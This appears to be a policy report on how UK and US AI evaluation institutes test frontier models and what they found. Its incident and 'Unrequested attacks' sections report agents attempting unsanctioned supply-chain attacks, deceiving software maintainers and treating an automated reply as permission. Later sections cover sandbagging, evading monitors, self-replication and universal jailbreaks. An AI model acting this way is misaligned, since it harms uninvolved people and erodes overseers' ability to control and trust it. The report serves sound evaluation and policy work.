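Testers then need something to compare the score with. On UK AISI's question sets, human experts at the institute with doctorates or equivalent professional experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, so a model that scores 50% on both has beaten them. The comparison also depends on how much time the experts had, whether they could search the internet, and whether they had a reason to try hard. The 20 hours given for The Last Ones is only an estimate, so any comparison with human attackers is rough.

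In 2024, UK AISI planned to decide how deeply to test a model based on earlier results. Staff would start with automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks to check and report. A worrying result would lead to another week or two of manual work, and a very worrying one to several weeks of testing by specialists. This saves effort, but staff could fail to study a dangerous model closely if the automated tests missed the early signs of danger. The institute called it an open question how well the automated tests predict the results of the slower ones.

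Finally, the institute reports what it found. It uses its findings in its work with developers, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. For the public, it usually publishes a post on its website, as it did for Mythos Preview.

### What the different tests measure

A cyber range is only one kind of test. Other harms need other methods, and some of them measure people as well as models.

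| Kind of test | What the testers do | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Ask a model many questions and mark the answers | Knowledge, and the ability to explain or troubleshoot |
| Agent task | Give a model tools and a goal that takes several steps | Ability to complete work without human help |
| Cyber range | Place a model in a simulated network and tell it to attack | How far it gets through a long attack |
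| Uplift study | Compare people who have a model's help with people who have ordinary tools, such as internet search | How much the model adds to what a person can already do |
| Persuasion study | Let people talk to a model and record their views | How far the model changes what people believe |
| Safeguard test | Ask specialists to try to get past a model's protections | How much expert time and effort this takes |
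| Behavioural test | Give a model a chance to do something forbidden in a simulation | How often it does so without an instruction |

Question sets are cheap to run and cover many topics, so institutes use them early. But a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may be of little help to someone doing that work. UK AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and uses them partly to decide where slower tests are worth running.

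For agent tasks, UK AISI often uses a format called "capture the flag", in which the model has to find a piece of data hidden in a target computer. Software can confirm success immediately. Each task tests a fairly narrow skill, whereas a cyber range requires the model to combine many skills over a long period, so a model might do well at the separate tasks and still fail in a cyber range.

Uplift studies come closest to answering the question many governments ask about biological and chemical weapons, which is whether a novice would get further with a model than with a search engine. Researchers have to find harmless tasks that are similar enough to the dangerous ones. The studies are slow and need careful design, so UK AISI doesn't consider them practical for every risk. It uses them to work out what level of ability would be worrying, then tracks that ability with faster automated tests.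 This is a sensible compromise, but it assumes that the relationship between test results and uplift stays the same as models and their users change.

Specialists can also explore a model more freely, which testers call red teaming. They might ask the model for help with each step of a particular crime and see how much it gives. Or they might start with a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see what the model comes up with. This can reveal things that prepared tests would miss. But it takes a lot of staff time, so testers usually try each scenario only once, which makes results hard to compare between models.

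Persuasion studies need human participants too, because nobody can tell from a model's text alone whether it will change a reader's mind. UK AISI published large experiments on political persuasion in *Science* in December 2025. In June 2026 it added RealityTest, a simpler test of honesty that checks in five languages whether AI systems say they are AI when users ask. A red line against AI systems posing as humans would need a test roughly like this.

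A safeguard test measures the protections around a model's abilities. A typical result is the number of hours experts needed to find a general way past the model's safety rules. If that number rises from one model to the next, the protections have improved, but the model's abilities may be just as dangerous if someone steals the model.

One weakness of behavioural tests is that the model may work out that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. A model that knows it is being watched may behave better than usual. It may also hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and UK AISI has tested ten methods for detecting this. A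 model that thinks its surroundings are not real might instead behave worse than usual. Simulations can therefore show that a bad behaviour is possible, but its rate in simulation is a poor estimate of its rate in ordinary use.

### A larger computing budget can change the result

Every attempt costs money, so testers limit the number of tokens, the time or the number of steps. These limits used to make little difference because many older models soon got stuck when they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake, as UK AISI explained in March 2026. Newer models can keep making progress for much longer.

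McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI measured how much the limits now matter. They gave five sets of tasks to six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts it was told whether its answers were right, and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When its record of the work grew too long, it replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued.

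The researchers then compared the usual budget for each set of tasks with a much larger one. The gains below are averages across the models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

| Set of tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget, in tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
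| TerminalBench (software engineering) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the one in mathematics comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the budgets were already generous. In medicine, though, the results barely changed even though the budget rose more than 600-fold, so a larger budget doesn't always help.

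A larger token budget seems to help models carry out cyber attacks. In earlier results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are minimums. No model that UK AISI tested completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens.

In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI estimated the length of capture-the-flag task at which a model has an 80% chance of success, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. The upward trend in task length among models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

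This is probably because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which tend to be the ones that most resemble a serious attack. The 14-hour figure is rough because it comes from a curve fitted to many results, and because human working time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a machine. UK AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set.

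These findings mean that a capability threshold has to specify how much computing the attacker can use. A ban on models that can take over a well-defended network is incomplete without that limit, since a hostile state could afford far more computing than a lone criminal. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report results across a range of budgets. Results at large budgets show what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and those at small budgets show how many other people could do the same. Testers would still need to update these results regularly, because an attack that is too expensive for most criminals this year may be cheap once the price of computing falls.

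The feedback a model gets during a test also has to match what a person attempting the harm would get. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each one was right, but by only 9.3 points when it didn't. Giving the model this information is reasonable in a cyber test, because a person breaking into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked. It is less reasonable in a test of advice to a novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The scoring also exaggerates the model's usefulness to a novice, because it counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most sets of tasks.

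### What the developer has to share

An institute can buy more computing power, but a rigorous test also needs things that only the developer can provide. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides these into time, access to the model, and information about it.

What an institute can test depends partly on how much time it has. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses with their existing tools, but usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. Longer testing may delay a release and require more of the developer's staff. The developer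 may also keep changing the model, so the version people eventually use differs from the one tested.

Testers can have different degrees of access to a model. With "black-box" access, they send prompts and read the answers. These tests can be much more informative if the developer supplies a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or turns off the filters around the model. The developer can also show testers the reasoning that the model writes before answering, which helps them tell a refusal or a deliberate failure from a real lack of ability. Without such help, or when testers have to wait for the public release, the safeguards may hide what the model can do.

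With "grey-box" access, testers can train the model further on their own examples and see the probability it gives to each possible next word. The extra training better shows the most a determined person could get the model to do, and the probabilities let testers make precise estimates from fewer attempts. "White-box" access lets them examine and alter the model's internal workings, which can expose behaviour that prompts would miss, such as a back door that only a secret phrase activates.

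Information from the developer helps testers decide where to look and how far to trust what they find. For example, a developer might say how much of the training data concerned dangerous subjects, or share the full results of its own tests. In practice, testers may get much less. When METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an OpenAI model, OpenAI assured METR that its findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. This assurance was of some use, but METR couldn't check it.

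Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels of access. They suggest black-box access with little information for a minor update, and grey-box access with more information for a model much more capable than its predecessor. They would reserve white-box access mainly for models with a dramatic jump in ability, or for cases where the release decision depends on the result.

Deeper access also makes leaks more likely. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, inviting testers to their offices, and giving them temporary accounts. They note that other industries already use such controls. Their argument relies on earlier research and discussions with experts. They didn't run the same evaluation at each level of access to see how many more dangers testers found, so it is still unclear how much rigour each extra degree of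 access adds.

Testers need more access to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that it has one. They may need only prompts, an unrestricted version of the model and a few genuine successes to show that the ability exists. Before arguing that it is absent, they have to rule out poor elicitation, deliberate failure and hidden behaviour. An institute with a week of black-box access can therefore warn of a dangerous ability, but it has little basis for concluding that the model lacks one.

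### When a test went wrong

Removing safeguards and giving models tools makes a test more realistic, but also more dangerous. In July 2026, for example, agents that UK AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which staff compared an existing cyber range with a new one by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. Staff had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Agents went beyond their task in 10 of the runs, and staff later counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

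In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the people who ran it. A human reviewer rejected the code. The institute investigated and found no real-world harm, but it wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the count may make the problem seem more widespread than it was.

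The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour, staff had ended the runs and isolated the machines. They also stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. But the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The institute caught it through general security monitoring and had no monitoring on the evaluation itself.

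The institute had deliberately given the agents the internet access they used, so they hadn't broken out of the sandbox. It had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the task. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with adequate instructions.

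UK AISI couldn't establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. This uncertainty matters for judging the model's character, but less for writing a red line, because the people the agent tried to deceive were real whatever it believed. A rule against certain actions would be much easier to apply than one that required proof of what a model knew.

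UK AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to the Australian outlet Cyber Daily. The disclosure was largely about the institute's own mistakes. That makes it hard to explain as publicity for the developers' powerful new tools, which is what some commentators suspected a run of such incidents to be, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

Other testers had made similar mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber evaluations that one outside partner had built for it. In those tests, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. OpenAI reported that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had notified it of another incident on 29 July, the day after UK AISI's discovery.

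In August UK AISI described three changes that it was making:

- **Internet access:** Staff now have to justify giving agents access to the internet, and the cyber ranges are getting finer controls over what agents can reach.
- **Monitoring:** New systems will watch an evaluation while it runs and flag or block actions outside its scope.
- **Design:** Staff will assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that each task has a solution by the intended route.

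It also planned an independent review by METR. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It has run demanding cyber tests since then, including Zero Energy. On 23 October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on the software project. It treated the attempt as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model had pursued its goal in a way people didn't intend.

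Better controls will make some tests less realistic. In September, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for the same kind of attack in a simulation, where no real software maintainer could be hurt. But a simulation has to be convincing, and a model cut off from the internet can't use everything a human attacker would find there. Testers will have to decide for each evaluation whether the extra realism is worth the risk to people who never agreed to take part.

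## What have the institutes' tests found?

UK AISI has published most of the detailed results on named models, and the clearest concern cyber attacks. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones, the 32-step range, before April 2026. By December, two models had beaten a much better defended network in every run that finished. The evidence on biology, self-replication and persuasion is mostly older and harder to connect with harm outside a laboratory.

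### Cyber attack

UK AISI published its results for the first two ranges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
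| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
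| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 12 (a technical fault stopped the other) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

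The Last Ones was an easy target, though. It had no security staff and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The model's failure on Cooling Tower is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. That range simulates a site with industrial control systems, but the model got stuck on the ordinary office computers.

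Some commentators who argued in the spring that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at cyber attack were relying partly on scores from the earlier, weaker checkpoint, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explained. On the narrower capture-the-flag tasks, the two models were in any case too close for their order to mean much. The Decoder gave GPT-5.5 a score of 71.4% at expert level and put it slightly ahead of Mythos Preview, although UK AISI's April figure for Mythos was 73%.

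UK AISI has also tried to measure how fast these abilities are growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. UK AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

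The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so it doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. A bigger problem is that the test has too few hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can't show how much longer a task the model could complete.

#### Zero Energy

UK AISI built Zero Energy partly because its older ranges had become too easy. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The range had automated protection software on its machines and a dedicated computer for administrators. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve it, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it almost three times as fast, at less than half the cost.

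UK AISI listed more caveats than the three that most coverage mentioned (disabled safeguards, no human defenders and the misconfigured router). Staff had switched off a Windows security feature because it worked badly with the simulation software, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users and was entirely on the fictional company's premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services. The models worked without internet access, and UK AISI didn't measure how much they could help a human attacker.

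Some of the differences from real life would have made the task harder. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the NCSC noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. UK AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could all improve the results, and Engadget reports that it treats the results as a minimum. The router error can't fully explain the results. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently faced the same network and failed every time, so something about the newer models made the difference.

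The result is strong evidence that the Astra models can find their own way through a protected network when nobody is trying to stop them, but it provides no evidence about whether they could avoid a competent security team. UK AISI plans a new version of the range with one starting point inside the network and one outside, which should show whether a model can also get in.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

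A developer can put safeguards around a closed model such as Astra, but anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to reach similar abilities.

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated this delay at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek, on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, with ten runs per model, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

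The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for cyber attack. UK AISI considers the evidence from ranges weaker because it has only a few. It also did little to tune the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

One full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which might make up for some of the difference in skill. The models' safeguards hardly affected the tests.

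The US centre has also assessed Chinese models. NIST lists evaluations of several DeepSeek models, including V4 Pro, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists an evaluation of GLM-5.2. The centre's mandate includes promoting American technology, which gives it an interest in finding that Chinese models are behind. This matters less where the British institute has tested the same models.

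In July the two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechInformed reported that it completed the simulated attack, but its average attempt ended at step 17. GLM-5.2 had averaged step 11, and the leading American models 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step numbers understate how far Kimi K3 was behind the American models.

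Kimi K3's average was close to the 16 steps that UK AISI had reported for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. If the runs are comparable, the delay was about five months, in line with the earlier estimate. The institutes also described Kimi K3 as able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself. UK AISI had described Mythos Preview in almost the same words in April. Mythos Preview was clearly better at the task, but Kimi K3 was about to become available for download with an ability that had caused alarm in the spring.

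In December Haigh estimated the delay at four to six months and predicted that open-weight models would probably have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. That is a sensible assumption for planning, but the July estimate can't show whether open-weight models will match even the spring's jump in ability. Zero Energy has since shown another jump.

### Biology and chemistry

UK AISI's main published evidence on biology and chemistry is in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025. The report covers models released up to October 2025 without naming them, so readers can see the trend but not how a particular model performed. UK AISI also withheld the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse.

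The question sets contained more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject, and each model usually attempted every question ten times. In 2022 models did much worse than human experts. By 2025 the best model's score in biology was 60% higher than the experts' 38%, or about 61%. On biology questions about experiments that had gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models did almost 90% better, or about 83%.

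In a more worrying study, UK AISI asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory plan for producing a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan as those who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect was large even at the low end.

Odds differ from probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the other group did. AI models graded the plans on a ten-point scale, and staff checked selected plans in a laboratory.

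Someone with a workable plan still has to carry it out. UK AISI reports that, in internal studies, novices with a model's help succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This doesn't prove that the extra use helped, because more determined people might both ask more questions and work harder. The models could find the genetic sequences needed to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering), but they struggled to put the whole design together correctly.

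As of late October 2026, UK AISI's list of publications included no comparable study of that year's general-purpose models. It did include two new biology studies, both about controls. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. The other tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biology tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will be less effective.

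The evidence supports concern about novices, but it doesn't measure what the newest models add. Cyber results from 2025 were badly out of date within a year, and the biology results may also be outdated.

### Safeguards

UK AISI staff posing as attackers found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested by late 2025. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful request. The jailbroken models' answers were almost as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

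Some protections had still improved a great deal. An expert took 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a public method. Doing the same with another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method. Such delays can be useful because a novice would probably need much longer, and the developer has more time to notice the attempt.

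But this comparison covers only two models, in one of the best-defended subjects. UK AISI found much weaker protection in other subjects and in some other recent models. More capable models weren't reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. UK AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

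In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak may therefore become a less useful measure of protection, since an attacker with the right software wouldn't need an expert.

### Persuasion

In UK AISI's experiments on political persuasion, larger models changed people's views more, and training a model specifically to persuade had an even bigger effect. With that training, small open-weight models could be about as persuasive as much larger ones. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, especially when testers told them to fill the conversation with facts.

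UK AISI thinks future gains in persuasiveness are more likely to come from better training of this kind than from larger models. More people could then run a persuasive system, because they wouldn't need one of the largest models. The experiments compared people's stated beliefs before and after a conversation, so they don't show whether anyone would act differently.

UK AISI's research on ordinary use is more reassuring. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of those who used chatbots, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research the 2024 general election in the week before the vote. In a separate experiment, people who looked up political issues with AI learned about as much as people who searched the internet, and their belief in misinformation fell by about the same amount. UK AISI cautions that other studies have found worse effects.

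These findings are compatible. A model can change people's minds when someone tells it to, but using a chatbot to look things up doesn't seem to leave people misinformed. The danger probably depends on who is operating the model and why, which a test of the model alone can't establish.

### Self-replication and hidden abilities

An AI system that could copy itself onto other computers would be hard to shut down. UK AISI tests for the necessary skills with a set of tasks called RepliBench, which include buying cloud computing time and passing financial companies' identity checks. The *Trends Report* uses 11 of RepliBench's 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded a 60% success rate.

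The tasks are simplified, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete several of them in sequence without anyone noticing. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model could copy itself 60% of the time. Models did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep their access. In 2025, UK AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen none try without being told to.

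It also looked for sandbagging. An automated search of more than 2,700 transcripts found no case in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform. In a few cases, a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently.

This search is less reassuring for newer systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection when testers told it to. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which UK AISI's search had relied on. These findings come mostly from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection, so they show that Astra can do so but not that it tends to.

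### Unrequested attacks

After the incident in July, UK AISI built a simulation to see whether OpenAI's models would also attack outside targets without permission. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with the filters against cyber misuse turned off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the testers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at a task and watched what it tried next.

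Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, meaning that it got malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The article doesn't give the number of runs. The first two percentages would fit 14 and 3 successes in 48 runs each, for example, in which case chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

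UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were part of the test. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on targets elsewhere in the simulation, so vague instructions are unlikely to fully explain the behaviour.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The 29.2% rate therefore partly reflects how the model handles an unclear answer. The rate could be lower where a person is available to respond, because they might refuse.

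The figure also depends on both willingness and skill, because it counts only completed attacks. A less capable model might try just as often and fail. Willingness probably increased too, since UK AISI found that Astra carried out a range of unauthorised attack activities more often than the older models. The institute's main reservation was that Astra may have acted differently because it recognised the simulation. Given the earlier incidents, the institute still thought it "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" in real conditions.

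OpenAI's own tests seem to suggest the opposite. The company reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often. The company concluded that Astra was less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions.

Both sets of results could be right. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas UK AISI designed a situation that gave it an incentive to attack. The rate can also differ greatly between configurations. MindStudio, a software company, reports that Astra took unauthorised actions in 2 of 500 simulated cyber runs, compared with 60 of 499 in an earlier configuration, though the cause of the drop is unclear. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to its system card that an absence of observed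 failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. UK AISI's result is more relevant to a ban on unauthorised attacks because it shows that the forbidden behaviour can happen.

### What changed as a result?

The best-documented repair followed a test by CAISI, the American institute. In July 2025 its staff examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. A skilled attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and act as the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company's work with the two institutes led to fixes for security flaws and stronger safeguards against biological misuse.

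OpenAI has an interest in presenting this cooperation as a success, but its account is more convincing than a general claim because it admitted to specific flaws in a product that people were already using. The UK government (2025) made only a general claim when it announced that its institute was helping companies "identify and fix vulnerabilities" before wide use. It named no company or flaw. The claim may well be true, since confidentiality would prevent the institute from giving examples, but outsiders can't check it.

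The tests' influence on advice to defenders is easier to trace. Haigh published the NCSC's advice alongside the Zero Energy results and drew on them directly. He told organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, take systems offline if they can't be updated or monitored, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He acknowledged that only the urgency of the advice was new. It is too early to know how many organisations have followed it.

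The spring's results had similar effects. After earlier tests on the ranges, UK AISI and the NCSC had already published joint advice on using AI for defence, *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. In April the government wrote to business leaders about the threat. One reaction in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* cited the institute's estimate of how fast attack abilities were growing. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials of frontier models to protect public bodies, and cites UK AISI's tests to explain why the trials matter.

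There is much less evidence that the institutes have changed a decision to release a model. OpenAI attributed its "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra to its own investigation and published it three months before the Zero Energy results, which supported the rating. UK AISI had tested Astra before release, and Socket's account of the launch already mentioned independent tests in which the model had exceeded its permitted scope. OpenAI still released it, with extra monitoring for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools. The company has linked its tighter controls to its own security incident in July and to Astra's abilities, so they can't clearly be credited to the institute.

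Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, attributed OpenAI's decision to suspend the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra to the company's internal safety tests. Punto Informatico wrote that the reason was the kind of behaviour UK AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra, a different model. The institute's work may have encouraged OpenAI to look for the problem, but nothing published shows that it did.

The American export controls of June 2026 did remove models from users after officials got round the models' safeguards. Public accounts don't attribute the discovery of that weakness to the US testing centre. The centre may gain more direct influence through government purchasing. It has agreed to support evaluations of AI systems that the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, is considering for a government platform called USAi. A developer whose system did badly in those evaluations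 could lose a government customer.

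## Which red lines have been proposed or made law?

Scientists, campaigners, companies and governments have all tried to set red lines for AI. EU law bans ten practices, and most of those bans concern what people do with AI. Limits on what AI systems can do, which are much closer to what the institutes test, exist mainly as proposals and company promises.

### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. In March 2024 they proposed five red lines, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

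- **Replication and improvement:** An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless a person explicitly approves and helps.
- **Power seeking:** It should not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** It should not make people substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or break the biological and chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyber attack:** It should not be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
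- **Deception:** It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

Most of these rules limit a system's abilities, and only the rule on power seeking is clearly about behaviour. A system that could copy itself without permission would break the rule on replication even if it never did so. The statement is therefore stricter than it may first appear, because a developer would have to stop before a dangerous ability emerged, rather than train the model not to use it.

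The rule on deception protects the other red lines, because tests can't show whether a model has crossed them if it can hide what it can do. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to, which is uncomfortably close to what the scientists wanted to prevent.

The scientists also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or ability. Countries whose regulations failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line, whereas at present the burden is usually on an institute to find any danger it suspects. The statement is not binding, and the scientists did not say how much evidence would be convincing.

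### What makes a red line workable?

The World Economic Forum paper lists nine behaviours that AI systems might have to avoid: copying themselves, breaking into computers, advising on weapons of mass destruction, physically attacking people, posing as humans, defaming people, discriminating, carrying out unauthorised surveillance and disclosing private information. The council members who wrote it were exploring the idea and stress that they are not recommending that governments adopt the list.

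In addition to their three criteria (clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality), they want a red line to be hard enough to comply with that a company can't satisfy it by adding a simple filter to a model's answers. They have in mind rules like those in aviation or nuclear power, where a company has to provide strong evidence that a system is safe before anyone uses it. A company could do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular purpose in a particular setting.

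The criteria are sensible, but they conflict. A ban on AI systems physically attacking people seems obviously justified, but many governments would refuse to sign it without an exception for authorised military systems. The council members would possibly allow that exception, but the rule would then no longer be the same everywhere. A rule requiring AI systems to disclose that they are AI comes closer to meeting all three criteria, since a tester can ask the system what it is.

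### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the UN General Assembly. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. It asks governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

By the middle of 2026 more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Some senior employees of AI developers also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not.

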